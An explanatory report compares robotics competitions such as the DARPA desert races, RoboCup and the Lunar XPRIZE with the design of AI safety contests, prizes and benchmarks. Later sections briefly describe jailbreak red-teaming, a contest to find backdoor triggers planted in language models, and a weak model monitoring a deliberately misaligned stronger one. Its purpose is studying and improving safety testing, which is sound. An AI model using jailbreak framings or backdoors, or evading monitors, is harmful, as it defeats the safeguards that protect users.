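# What robotics grand challenges suggest about designing AI safety competitions

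## What robotics challenges and AI safety competitions are

A robotics challenge is a public competition in which several teams run their robots on the same task, under rules that the organiser publishes in advance. Roboticists have held such events since the early 1990s, with robots that play soccer, drive across deserts, pick groceries off shelves and search caves. AI safety competitions use a similar format for alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Most date from the 2020s. In both fields, the organiser sets the rules and does the scoring, and the entrant is the person, team or AI system that competes.

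A robot race tests whether a system can do something, such as cross a desert, whereas a safety competition often tests whether a system will never do something, such as help a stranger build a weapon. No finite number of trials can show that a system will never do something.

### Fixed rules, grants, demonstrations and private tests

Amazon's first Picking Challenge, held in Seattle in 2015, is a simple example of a competition with fixed rules. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve listed products off a warehouse shelf and put them in a container. A correct pick earned 10 points if the product was alone in its bin, 15 if it had one neighbour and 20 if it had more. Teams lost 3 points for dropping the product, 5 for damaging anything and 12 for taking out the wrong thing,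 and they got no extra points for an elegant method. The organisers prepared five ways of stocking the shelf, each worth up to 190 points, and every team drew one at random ten minutes before its run.

An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. Unlike a grant, which pays researchers before they do the work, it leaves entrants to carry most of the cost of failing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles on these terms. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract. Stanford University's team had backers including Volkswagen, Red Bull and a venture capital firm. Every vehicle had failed in the previous year's race, so DARPA had kept its $1 million. DARPA did not always rely on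 prizes alone; after a 2013 trial of disaster-response robots, it offered eight teams up to $1 million each to keep working towards the final.

In a laboratory demonstration, the researchers choose the robot, the task, the room and which run to show. In a private test, someone else may choose the task, but the public learns only what the tester or the developer decides to release. AI companies do much of their pre-launch safety testing this way.

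DARPA used videos and site visits to select teams for its 2005 race. It asked each team for a five-minute video and received 136. Its staff then watched 118 vehicles drive a standard course of about 200 metres. DARPA invited 43 teams to a qualifying event and let 23 start the race. It found that scores on both the videos and the site visits correlated with how the vehicles did later. Evidence from outside the public event was therefore informative, at least when one examiner set the criteria and assessed every team.

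### Why roboticists competed in public

The usual argument for public robotics competitions begins with the difficulty of comparing robots. Laboratories typically reported results for one robot, on tasks they had chosen, in the building where they had made it. In *Robot Competitions*, Behnke criticized "proof by video" because a robot that works once on film may not work every time, or under slightly less controlled conditions. A competition gives every robot the same task, so machines with different parts and software can be compared by goals scored or minutes taken to finish a course.

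A robotics competition also requires teams to get their robots running in an unfamiliar place, at a time someone else chose. In *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) argued that this changes what people build, because designs that are hard to maintain or adapt become risky.

They also argued that competing in front of an audience forces researchers to reveal failures they tend not to publish. About half of the 26 teams at Amazon's first event scored nothing. Correll and colleagues then surveyed the teams, and answers from 25 of them made it possible to compare the designs that failed with those that worked. They would have been unlikely to find a similar sample in the published literature.

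A public failure is crude evidence because, as Anderson and colleagues conceded, the audience sees that something went wrong but may not know why. A robot that stops mid-run could have a faulty camera, decision rule or motor. Behnke wanted organisers to add separate tests of subsystems for this reason, and to make teams publish detailed technical descriptions afterwards. DARPA required a technical paper from each team in 2005 and put the papers online.

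### The main robotics events

In this report, a grand challenge is a public competition built around one hard, concrete goal that no existing system can meet when the organiser announces it. RoboCup, the robot soccer federation, uses the term differently. It reserves "grand challenge project" for goals with significant social impact and calls its own effort a "landmark project", since a robot that plays soccer will not by itself change the economy. RoboCup still has a concrete goal, which is for a team of humanoid robots to beat the World Cup holders under official rules by the middle of the century.

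| Event | Date | Task | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI robot contests | From 1992 | Move around an arena, later offices and homes, and find or fetch objects | Placings and awards |
| RoboCup | From 1997 | Play soccer, in leagues for different kinds of robot | League titles |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | March 2004 | Drive 142 miles of desert without a driver in under 10 hours | $1 million |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | October 2005 | Drive 132 miles of desert without a driver in under 10 hours | $2 million |
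| DARPA Urban Challenge | November 2007 | Drive in traffic: merge, pass, park and cross intersections | $2 million |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | 2012 to 2015 | Carry out disaster-response jobs under human supervision | $2 million |
| Amazon Picking Challenge | 2015 to 2017 | Take products from storage and, later, also put them away | $80,000 (2017) |
| DARPA Subterranean Challenge | 2017 to 2021 | Search tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects | $2 million |
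| Avatar XPRIZE | 2018 to 2022 | Let a person act at a distance through a robot | $5 million |

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), as it was then called, held its first contest in San Jose in July 1992, although Anderson and colleagues date the series to 1991. Amazon renamed its event the Amazon Robotics Challenge in 2017, and that year's first prize was $80,000, according to Gizmodo Australia's *Australia Won the Amazon Robotics Challenge with Cartman* (2017). XPRIZE (2022), a non-profit organisation that runs incentive competitions, gave a $5 million prize to a single team. The Subterranean Challenge also had a software-only contest in simulated caves and tunnels, and DARPA (2021) paid the winner $750,000.

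These events also differ in how much a human may help. The desert races required full autonomy. The Avatar XPRIZE was about teleoperation, the control of a robot by a remote human. The Robotics Challenge aimed for what DARPA called "task-level" autonomy, a middle ground in which an operator sends a command such as "Open the door", and the robot finds the handle and works out the movements. DARPA degraded the radio link in the final to make steering every limb from a distance a poor strategy.

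### Three instruments in AI safety

In a red-teaming contest, people or programs try to make an AI system break its safety rules. They usually use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should have prevented. One example is a request for dangerous instructions presented as a scene from a novel. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, about two thousand visitors each had 50 minutes on a laptop to try to make chatbots from several companies misbehave.

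Organisers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of forbidden behaviours that someone managed to produce at least once. If participants make ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden behaviours, and ten of those 1,000 attempts succeed, each on a different behaviour, the first rate is 1% and the second is 10%.

A safety prize is an inducement prize for research meant to make AI systems safer. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, offered up to $50,000 for a good proposal on how to get a model to report what it knows, even where its training might reward it for telling people what merely looks right. Entrants sent in written ideas, which the organisers had to judge by reading rather than by watching vehicles drive a course.

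The remaining instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems over time. Many benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public ranking that the organiser updates as entries arrive. JailbreakBench, from 2024, includes 100 harmful behaviours and ranks both attacks on models and defences against those attacks. Benchmarks lack a set date, one of the features roboticists valued in their challenges. Entrants can try repeatedly, and they can study the test between attempts unless the organiser withholds part of it. In a held-out test, entrants cannot see the conditions or data while they prepare. DARPA's 2005 race was a held-out test because teams received the exact route only two hours before their start.

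### Exploits, point solutions and transfer

Any fixed score gives entrants a reason to exploit the rules. Rule exploitation means raising the score in ways the rules don't forbid, without the ability the competition was meant to test. According to Anderson and colleagues, entrants in the early AAAI contests already had to explain that they had done well through good science, without using loopholes or last-minute hacks. Similarly, if a safety benchmark counts only how many harmful requests a model refuses, a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

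A point solution is a system built for one competition's exact conditions that fails when those conditions change, whether or not it involves a trick. One robot at the 1992 AAAI contest, Scarecrow, moved almost at random and recognised the target poles by touch, because its builders had fitted each pole with a ring of steel wool at the height of the robot's antennae. It would have found none of the poles without the steel wool, but with it the robot found seven of the ten in 20 minutes, ahead of some far more sophisticated machines.

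Both problems are examples of Goodhart's law, the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Aiming at a test reduces its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is named after.

Organisers hope for transfer, which is the use of a method, tool, finding or trained person from a competition somewhere outside it. Losing can also lead to transfer. Sebastian Thrun, who later led Stanford's desert racing team, told AAAI that failures at its 1994 contest persuaded him that robots needed "a big leap forward in robustness". He turned to probabilistic algorithms, which let a robot account for how reliable its sensors are, and he credits that work with shaping the vehicle that won in 2005. This is one researcher's account of his own career, and nobody can say what he would have worked on otherwise, but it does describe a way that losing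 could lead to transfer.

### Showing an ability and showing the absence of a failure

A single success can show that something is possible. After five vehicles finished the 2005 course, DARPA told Congress that they "demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. That claim was fair, but the agency wrote in the same passage that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge". The race could not have shown otherwise, because DARPA had kept safety mostly out of the ranking. It closed the area to teams, spaced the starts five minutes apart and had a crew follow each vehicle with a remote stop switch.

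The race could not measure even reliability well, since each vehicle made only one run. A vehicle that could finish only half the time had a 50% chance of finishing that day. Behnke's complaint about videos also applies to a single public run, though the team cannot choose which run people see.

Safety questions are harder still, because testing a random sample of requests can't show that a model never fails. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that testers see no failures in *n* randomly drawn requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.003 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 5%. Testers who see no failures in 1,000 requests can therefore rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. The general bound is about 3/*n*, which shrinks with more trials but never reaches zero. For a service that answers ten million requests a day, a failure rate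 of 0.3% means 30,000 failures a day.

That is the favourable case, because it assumes that people will use the model the way the testers sampled it. Attackers instead search for a phrasing that works and can then share it.

Not every safety competition has this problem. Someone who enters a method for catching a model's lies is demonstrating an ability, as a racing team does, and the problem arises only when a developer wants to rely on the method never to miss. Red-teaming contests face it from the start. One jailbreak proves that a failure exists, just as one finish proved that a vehicle could cross the desert, but if nobody breaks the model, the organiser learns only that these participants did not find a way in the time they had. How strong this evidence is depends on how many people tried, how skilled they were, how long they spent and what they could win, so an organiser who announces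 an unbroken model needs to publish those facts too.

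## Deciding whether a competition suits the problem

A funder facing a hard problem can hold a competition or spend the same money on grants, salaries or a contract with a firm. Advocates of competitions usually cite DARPA's three driverless-vehicle races. The races went well, but prize money covered only a small part of their cost, which matters to anyone who hopes to repeat them.

### The three DARPA races

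On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles competed on a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 miles before taking a hairpin turn too fast. One vehicle hit a fence, another reversed when it encountered sagebrush, and some never moved, according to a *Scientific American* article that DARPA later quoted to Congress. DARPA announced a second race the next day, according to *The DARPA Grand Challenge: Ten Years Later* (DARPA, 2014).

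That race drew 195 applications, up from 106, with 160 of them from new teams. By the end of an eight-day qualifying event, DARPA had narrowed the field to 23 vehicles. On 8 October 2005 these vehicles started a 132-mile route with tunnels, gravel roads and more than 50 sharp turns, ending in a steep pass with a sheer drop on one side. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of a Carnegie Mellon vehicle. Two others finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth finisher, a truck called TerraMax, needed about 13 hours of driving. DARPA stopped it at sunset, left it in the desert overnight with its engine and autonomous systems running, and let it finish the next day.

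Most of the field did far worse, and the median vehicle covered only 26 miles, a fifth of the course. Still, all but one went further than the best vehicle had gone 19 months earlier. DARPA attributed the improvement largely to software. Every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing, so a team could make progress by rewriting its code and testing it on another drive. Stanford started with a commercial Volkswagen and drove it autonomously for many hundreds of miles before the race.

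For the Urban Challenge in November 2007, DARPA built a mock city course at an air base in Victorville, California, where the vehicles had to drive among moving traffic. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, counted 89 applicants, while PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge*, a page by Princeton's team, gives 86. DARPA visited 53 teams, invited 35 to qualifying races and let 11 into the final, where six finished. DARPA could no longer pick the winner on time alone, because vehicles also had to obey traffic law. GCN (2007), a government technology news site, reported that 150 DARPA officials judged the driving using copies of the California Driver Handbook. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000.

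### What the races cost and who paid

DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 event, on top of the $2 million prize. A budget that covered only the prize would have left out about four-fifths of the total. The money paid for contractors, site visits, wildlife surveys, a radio network covering 500 square miles and the lease of 30 pickup trucks. More than 200 people worked on the event in its last two weeks.

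The prize money alone seems too small to explain why serious teams entered. Divided among the 195 applicants, $2 million is about $10,000 each. A team that cared only about money would enter if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* is the prize and *c* is the cost of competing. With a one-in-ten chance at $2 million, such a team should have spent no more than $200,000, which for a team of about 50 people, like Stanford's, is $4,000 per person. For the serious teams, the condition must have been closer to *pV* + *B* > *c*, where *B* is the value of everything else a team gets out of competing.

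Some of *B* came from sponsors. Volkswagen's researchers led the work on Stanford's vehicle, and employees of a venture capital firm ran the team's fundraising and publicity. Much of the rest was unpaid work. The 43 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members, who DARPA said gave "a significant portion of their personal time". If each gave 200 hours, valued at $50 an hour, they contributed $10 million, five times the prize. Reputation mattered too, and according to Kay, DARPA's managers even considered offering a non-monetary reward. Oshkosh, the truck maker behind TerraMax, had a product in mind, and within four months it was demonstrating the technology on an army supply truck. Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018) point out in *A theory of grand innovation prizes* that grand prizes usually also let winners patent their work, so a winner can profit from an invention long after spending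 the prize money.

Sponsors like prizes partly because they draw in other people's money. The aircraft firm Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight in 2004, and the X Prize Foundation estimated that all the teams together spent over $100 million. Kay reports a rule of thumb that a prize should cover a quarter to a third of the expected research cost. But this saves money only for the sponsor. Others still pay the rest, and only three of the 26 X Prize teams made a test flight of any kind.

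By 2007 DARPA had stopped relying on teams to raise their own money. According to Kay, funding for the Urban Challenge was $24 million. Half of that was seed money, with up to $1 million for each of 11 teams that had submitted competitive proposals. Another $3.5 million went to prizes and about $8.5 million to the event itself. So by the end, the best-known prize series in robotics was setting aside more than three times as much for grant-like funding as for prizes.

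### When a prize should beat a grant

Economists call grants "push" funding and prizes "pull" funding. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, Williams reviewed the academic literature and found wide agreement that prizes are poorly suited to basic research, because a sponsor must define the result in advance and the most valuable discoveries are often those nobody thought to ask for. Prizes look more suitable when the sponsor has a clear goal but doesn't know how to reach it.

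Delaney, in *AI safety prizes* (2026), turned this into criteria for AI safety funders. One is that the winner should be hard to predict, since otherwise the funder can pay the obvious candidate directly. Applicants know things about their own ability that they cannot easily prove to a grant committee, and a prize lets them act on it. The 2005 race fits fairly well. A committee choosing after the 2004 race would probably have backed Carnegie Mellon, with decent results, but it might have missed Stanford, which only formed its team in July 2004. It would almost certainly have missed Gray Team of Metairie, Louisiana, which finished fourth, while the entries from Caltech, Cornell and Princeton all stopped within 10 miles.

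A solution should also be much easier to check than to find. Delaney says this is true of mathematical proofs but not of policy work, where judging whether an idea is good can be harder than coming up with it. DARPA's races became harder to judge as the task came closer to driving safely. DARPA used a clock to judge the 2005 race and 150 officials with handbooks to judge the 2007 race.

Publicity should help, because fame can draw more effort than the money alone would. Oren's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes how DARPA cared enough about publicity to have two presenters of the television show *MythBusters* host its 2007 webcast. But a large prize does not guarantee attention. Austin, commenting on the forum copy of Delaney's post, argued that funders overrate the size of the prize and underrate the work of chasing potential entrants and giving them quick feedback. He thought a blog's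 book review contest had found better writing than some essay prizes that offered far more money.

Finally, entrants need some way to pay for the work before anyone wins. This condition is the easiest to overlook, because people who can't meet it never apply. Delaney warns that good researchers may be too poor or too cautious to compete. Williams notes that academics in particular may need a grant or an industrial partner to keep going. Seed money helps, and Kay credits it with keeping some of the best small teams in the 2007 race. But it also requires the sponsor to choose promising teams in advance, which the prize was supposed to make unnecessary.

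Critics also object that competing teams duplicate each other's work. How wasteful this is depends on how different the teams are. If each team has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An eleventh team adds only two percentage points, although it costs as much as the first. If the teams all use the same method and would fail together, even a second team adds very little. Duplication is therefore least wasteful at the start, when nobody knows which approach will work.

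Sharing a finding helps a team's rivals, so teams keep their findings secret, which makes the waste worse. The technical papers DARPA published were one remedy. ARC Prize (2026), a contest for AI reasoning systems, requires official entrants to release their solutions as open source, and set two milestone dates before the final deadline. Delaney suggests paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, if teams share them.

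He also argues that funders with fast-growing investments should prefer prizes because prizes let them pay later. A reader of his post pointed out that waiting also costs the entrants money. If both sides can double their money in a year, a researcher will value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today. The delay saves money only when the funder's investments grow faster than the entrants' would.

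This theory has little evidence behind it. A 2026 bill in the US Congress would direct the National Science Foundation to run AI competitions with prizes of at least $1 million. A summary of the bill from the Office of Senator Cory Booker, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), calls such competitions "proven tools". But Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs prizes, concedes that systematic evidence on whether winning innovations would have happened anyway "is still emerging". Williams found only a few studies that had made progress on that question. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, studied samples of inventors from Britain, France and the United States and concluded that the famous historical cases, including Britain's Longitude Prize, may mislead.

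DARPA's races have the same weakness. Driverless vehicles improved enormously between 2004 and 2005, but nobody can observe how much they would have improved in those 19 months without a race, and DARPA was also funding a good deal of other research on such vehicles at the time. The races probably sped up progress, but nobody knows by how much.

### The Google Lunar XPRIZE

A prize can do some good even if nobody wins it. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) proposed judging large prizes separately on their objectives, design and performance, and applied the scheme to a $10 million contest for efficient cars. Judged this way, the 2004 desert race met one of its main objectives, bringing new people into the field, although it had no winner.

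The Google Lunar XPRIZE is harder to judge. In 2007 XPRIZE offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. Physics Today's *The demise of the Google Lunar X Prize* (2018) reports that the organisers extended the 2014 deadline by more than three years, then gave up in January 2018 when none of the five remaining teams could launch in time. Two teams were waiting for rockets that were still in development. At least two had not raised the money for their missions, which would each cost more than $50 million.

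The prize was generous by the usual rule of thumb, at up to 40% of that cost. But even if one of the five teams was certain to succeed, and all had the same chance, its expected value to each team was only $4 million. Investors had to believe a lunar business would make up the rest. One team's chief executive called the competition "a sweetener" and said it had never been the business case. The failure of 2004 was much easier to recover from because a desert team could fix its software and try again the next year, while the lunar teams could not afford a first attempt.

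XPRIZE did pay $6 million for intermediate milestones, and it credits the contest with over $420 million in private investment. It also notes that former competitors founded Intuitive Machines, whose Odysseus lander became the first private craft to land on the Moon in 2024. But Odysseus flew under a NASA contract. Scientific American reported in March 2025 that NASA's programme of fixed-price deliveries had funded all three US commercial landing attempts until then. According to Aerospace America (2025), NASA's share of the first four missions was $386 million, an average of $96.5 million each, which is almost five times the XPRIZE grand prize. Only one of the four was a complete success. NASA agreed to pay $176.7 million for a more recent delivery.

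The contest may well have brought together people who later built landers, but it did not pay for the landers. A sponsor who needed something on the Moon would have done better with contracts.

Prizes can also go unclaimed because of how the sponsor wrote the goal. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost under 25 cents and give immediate results that health workers with a primary education could read after two hours' training. Nobody won, and one analyst whom Williams cites blamed the number of requirements.

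### Four AI safety problems

Finding a planted backdoor meets the conditions best. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, and whoever planted it knows the right answer. In early 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the triggers in three language models. According to the organisers' results, relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved a small warm-up model and three solved the first main model, but nobody fully solved the other two. A grant committee would have had no obvious way to pick those three people beforehand.

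The contest was more expensive than it looks. Each main model had 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is too large for an average user to run, as *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by another entrant, notes. The organisers therefore gave entrants remote access to the models' answers and internal activity. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, says the organisers also "apparently" used 20,000 hours of GPU time to plant the backdoors. At $2.50 an hour, that would add $50,000, as much as the prize.

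Only the organisers of Jane Street's contest could easily check answers. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported solving all three models, but the organisers later said that nobody had. Kruger had at first expected a "flag", the password-like string that confirms success in computer security contests. Even the organisers' answer key was imperfect. The official trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but merely mentioning pi often set off the behaviour. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a tidier arrangement, in which the right sentence visibly sets off the behaviour and the organiser publishes a cryptographic commitment to the answer before launch, so it cannot change the answer later.

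Breaking a safeguard also suits a competition. People with very different backgrounds can try it, an attempt costs little, and an organiser can rerun a successful attack to confirm it. The difficulty is publicity, since Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive areas, and a full account of the winning attack may also be a set of instructions for misuse. An organiser can advertise the contest but hold back the details of the attack until the developer has fixed the weakness. The sponsor gets a collection of ways the safeguard fails, but no guarantee that it is secure.

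It is harder to decide whether a competition suits the problem of verifying how computing hardware is used. If governments or companies agreed to limit the training of new AI models, they would need a way to confirm that a data centre was running only existing ones. Delaney thinks this is the most promising area for prizes, because engineers can specify much of what they need. He suggests paying for a working prototype that meets set cost and quality targets, or promising in advance to buy a certain number of devices. An entrant could show the promise to investors, which would help with the Lunar XPRIZE's problem.

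A competition may not suit the problem, for two reasons. A prototype can pass every functional test and still have a flaw that lets a determined owner cheat, so the organiser would have to pay skilled attackers as well as builders. The likely winners may also be easy to name. *Industrializing a small field* urges AI safety funders to approach experts in neighbouring fields directly. It reports finding no public sign that any funder had contacted Aumann and Lindell, two researchers whose framework for dealing with covert cheating the small literature on AI verification had already adopted. A funder that can list the right people should probably contact them first. A prize makes sense for well-specified components, with seed money for those who have to build hardware.

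Solving alignment is a poor fit for a competition because nobody can yet describe a solution in enough detail for a judge to recognise one. Delaney is pessimistic about drafting technical criteria even for narrow parts of the problem. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that a diverse panel would award once it agreed, with high certainty, that someone had solved alignment. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward badly. Entrants would also have to guess, years ahead, what would persuade the panel.

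Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied the idea of a very large alignment prize in 2022 and concluded that the main bottleneck was the lack of a good enough question. It guessed that a moderately successful contest might attract 175,000 hours of research, which for a $1 billion prize comes to about $5,700 an hour. The estimate took a couple of days and rests on a loose comparison with famous mathematics prizes, so it is rough, but the hourly figure would have to be at least ten times too high for the prize to look cheap beside a salary. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that salaries buy something close to full-time work. Grants are already available on some scale. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has gathered £27 million for its Alignment Project and announced a first group of 60 grantees, whose funding covers people, time and computing.

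Smaller pieces of the problem may still suit a contest. Delaney suggests, for example, that entrants use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches harmful actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned model. The supervisor would have to reach a minimum reliability within a fixed computing budget. An organiser could score this automatically, but whether a good score meant much outside the contest would depend on how well the organiser chose the task.

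### A checklist before announcing a prize

1. Write down what a winning entry must do, invent a few borderline entries, and ask outsiders to judge them. If they disagree about who should win, fund researchers directly.
2. Ask several experts to name the likely winners. If they all give the same names, offer those people a grant or a contract.
3. Estimate the cost of a serious entry and compare it with the prize multiplied by a good team's chance of winning. Find out who would cover the gap. If no sponsor, employer or future customer would, add seed money or choose another instrument.
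4. Budget for judges, equipment and computing separately from the prize. In 2005 these running costs came to almost four times the prize.
5. Consider what a hostile reader could do with the winning entry. If the answer is serious, restrict who may enter or what they may publish.
6. Decide what entrants must share, and whether to pay for partial results along the way.
7. Secure the prize money before the announcement, and settle what will happen if nobody wins. An organiser with no experience should start with a small, short contest, as Kay advises.

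## Choosing the task and what it does to a field's research

Teams build equipment, train students and write papers around a competition's task, some of them for decades, so the choice of task can shape far more research than the prize pays for. Robotics competitions have set very different tasks, from serving snacks at a party to crossing a measured strip of gravel.

### Serving food and attending a conference

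In the mid-1990s, robots in the AAAI contests worked in mock offices, where they made deliveries, picked up litter and, in 1996, found an empty room and called a meeting. They improved steadily until many people considered these tasks solved, at least within the contest. For 1997 the organisers set four new tasks. Robots could look for "life" on a simulated, rock-strewn patch of Mars, find a remote control in a mock home, vacuum the home or serve hors d'oeuvres at the conference reception. A later AAAI challenge asked a robot to attend the conference, which meant finding the registration desk, signing in and giving a talk.

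Teams learned things from serving food that they could not have learned in an empty arena. Touch screens and speech recognition worked badly at a noisy party, and people's reactions to a robot waiter made it hard for the robot to get around the room. The event was popular, but the guests helped judge it, and a robot could do well through better navigation, clearer speech or simply more charm. The tasks also kept changing, which made it hard to tell whether one year's robots were better than the previous year's. The remote-control event placed the heaviest demands on the robots' perception, and few teams entered, so it produced little evidence about the skill it was supposed to encourage.

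RoboCup@Home, a household-robot league founded in 2006, had similar trouble with scoring. According to *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home (2019 version)* (2019), judges at first marked each test only as passed or failed, which made a robot's performance hard to analyse. In 2008 the league divided its tests into steps. After a sustained fall in scores, it switched in 2014 to measuring separate abilities, and it repeated trials to reduce the effect of luck.

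### RoboCup's distant goal

RoboCup's soccer leagues have kept the same mid-century goal since the 1990s. RoboCup calls soccer both a "landmark project" and a "standard problem". A landmark project has a goal that appeals to the public and requires a series of breakthroughs, which industry can then use for other things. RoboCup's model is the Apollo programme. A standard problem is one that many researchers share to test rival methods. Its model is chess, where a program's rating showed how strong it was.

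These two aims conflict. A landmark project needs harder rules as the robots improve, whereas a standard problem needs stable rules so that people can compare results from different years. RoboCup has mostly favoured the landmark. Its technical committees review the rules every year, in discussion with participants, and use roadmaps that look five to ten years ahead. Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues (2015), in *Humanoid Robots in Soccer*, traced the changes in the humanoid league, including these:

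| Year | What the league changed | What teams then had to work on |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Held its first contest: balancing on one leg, penalty kicks and a freestyle display | Standing and kicking, often by remote control |
| 2005 | Introduced two-a-side matches for small robots | Moving quickly and reliably around a field |
| 2010 | Stopped adding extra lights | Seeing in whatever light the hall had |
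| 2013 | Painted both goals yellow and removed the last landmark poles | Telling one end of the field from the other |
| 2014 | Raised the height limit for small robots from 60 to 90 cm | Building larger robots |
| 2015 | Laid artificial grass and adopted a mostly ordinary ball | Walking on soft ground and finding a ball without a special colour |

Research priorities followed the rules fairly closely. Up to about 2008, fast walking and strong kicking won matches. Once most teams could walk reliably on flat carpet, they turned to working out where their robots were and getting them to play together. Yearly rule changes did not always keep the league ambitious, though. In 2013 RoboCup's trustees complained that all the leagues were making incremental improvements instead of working toward the 2050 goal, and the humanoid league raised its height limit in response.

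Because its rules and playing conditions change, robot soccer has no equivalent of a chess rating. A chess program from 1990 can still play one from today under the same rules, but a robot built for flat carpet and an orange ball can't play on grass with a white one. Goals per game are a poor substitute. The average fell when the league enlarged the field for medium-sized robots in 2011, but rose slightly when it enlarged the field for small robots in 2014.

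### Robot soccer in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, RoboCup (2025) announced that it would concentrate its international soccer competitions on humanoids. Its leagues for wheeled robots and simulated players will end in 2027. The large humanoid competition grew from four teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026. UT Austin (2026) attributes this growth to the many teams that used the same commercial robot, the Booster T1.

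The best teams are now far ahead of the rest. Tsinghua University's team won the adult-size title in 2025, beating China Agricultural University 5:3 in the final, and defended it in 2026. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes part of the team's software, a controller that learned to chase and kick the ball entirely in simulation. The paper reports that the team scored 76 goals and conceded 11 over two competitions using this controller. Among medium-sized robots, the German team B-Human won every soccer event it entered in 2026, often by ten goals.

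Regular matches that year had three or five robots a side. On 5 July 2026, B-Human also beat HTWK Robots of Leipzig 4:0 in what RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the first 11-against-11 match between humanoids. The field was 308 square metres, about 4% of the area of a full-sized pitch. Even good teams still make basic errors. UT Austin's robots, which finished fourth of 22, repeatedly tried to pass free kicks to teammates who were not on the field. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) admit in *B-Human '26* that their champion robots cannot reliably detect the goals. Gerndt and colleagues estimated that each generation of robots takes three to five years to mature. At that rate, RoboCup has time for five to eight more generations before 2050.

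B-Human's success also suggests a risk in choosing a single task. Its team play draws on the simulation and small-robot leagues, which have long experience of coordinating many players. Each robot has to assign players to positions so that the longest walk is as short as possible. Ten field players can be assigned in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways, and checking them all took 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a robot that updates its plans 60 times a second. B-Human adopted a published method that is about 7,000 times faster. Teams in the simulation leagues could work on such problems without first getting a robot to stand up. After 2027 they will have to find another international competition or join teams that own humanoids.

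### The search-and-rescue arenas

A fire department buying a robot can't compare products if every manufacturer tests on its own pile of rubble. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops reproducible tests. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) calls NIST's benchmarks the best known for mobile robots.

The arenas of RoboCup's rescue league come from the same effort. Each arena is divided into lanes, and each lane has a particular difficulty, such as gravel on a 15-degree slope, pallets topped with pipes, or stairs at up to 45 degrees. The operator sits where they cannot see the robot. Under the rules of the RoboCupRescue Robot League (2025), a trial allows 20 minutes of operation, and the robot drives the lane up to ten times in the first ten minutes. The time limit is meant to give a capable robot enough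 repetitions to measure its reliability, which DARPA's single desert run could not do. Anyone can compare two teams' results, even from different countries, if the teams use the same settings and time limit. Emergency services use the resulting standard tests to evaluate commercial robots and train operators.

The scoring still reflects a research agenda of encouraging autonomy. Driving the length of a lane autonomously earns ten points, compared with one point by remote control, so a team that completes ten traverses by remote control only ties with a team whose robot completes one by itself. A fire department buying a robot this year might well prefer the first team's, and it can compare robots by completed traverses instead of points.

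Separate lanes make failures easier to explain than they were at AAAI's parties, but a robot that can climb stairs and cross gravel may still get lost in a building. The league therefore has teams attempt the lanes one at a time in the preliminary rounds, in sequences in the semi-finals and all together in the final.

### Who chooses the questions

Participants help shape RoboCup's rules. According to *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), they propose directions based partly on what they expect their funded projects to cover. This keeps the rules close to current research but favours problems that already have funding.

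When a company runs the competition, it can make these decisions alone. Waymo, the driverless-car firm that began as a Google project, has held yearly contests since 2020 using recordings from its own cars. *Challenges as catalysts* (Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske, 2024) examines the first few. Waymo provided the data, labels, questions and scoring method. One task was to draw boxes around the objects in a set of camera images. First prize was $15,000, about a ninth of a Waymo software engineer's annual base pay. In 2023 only winners received a prize, which was up to $10,000 in credit for Google's cloud computing service.

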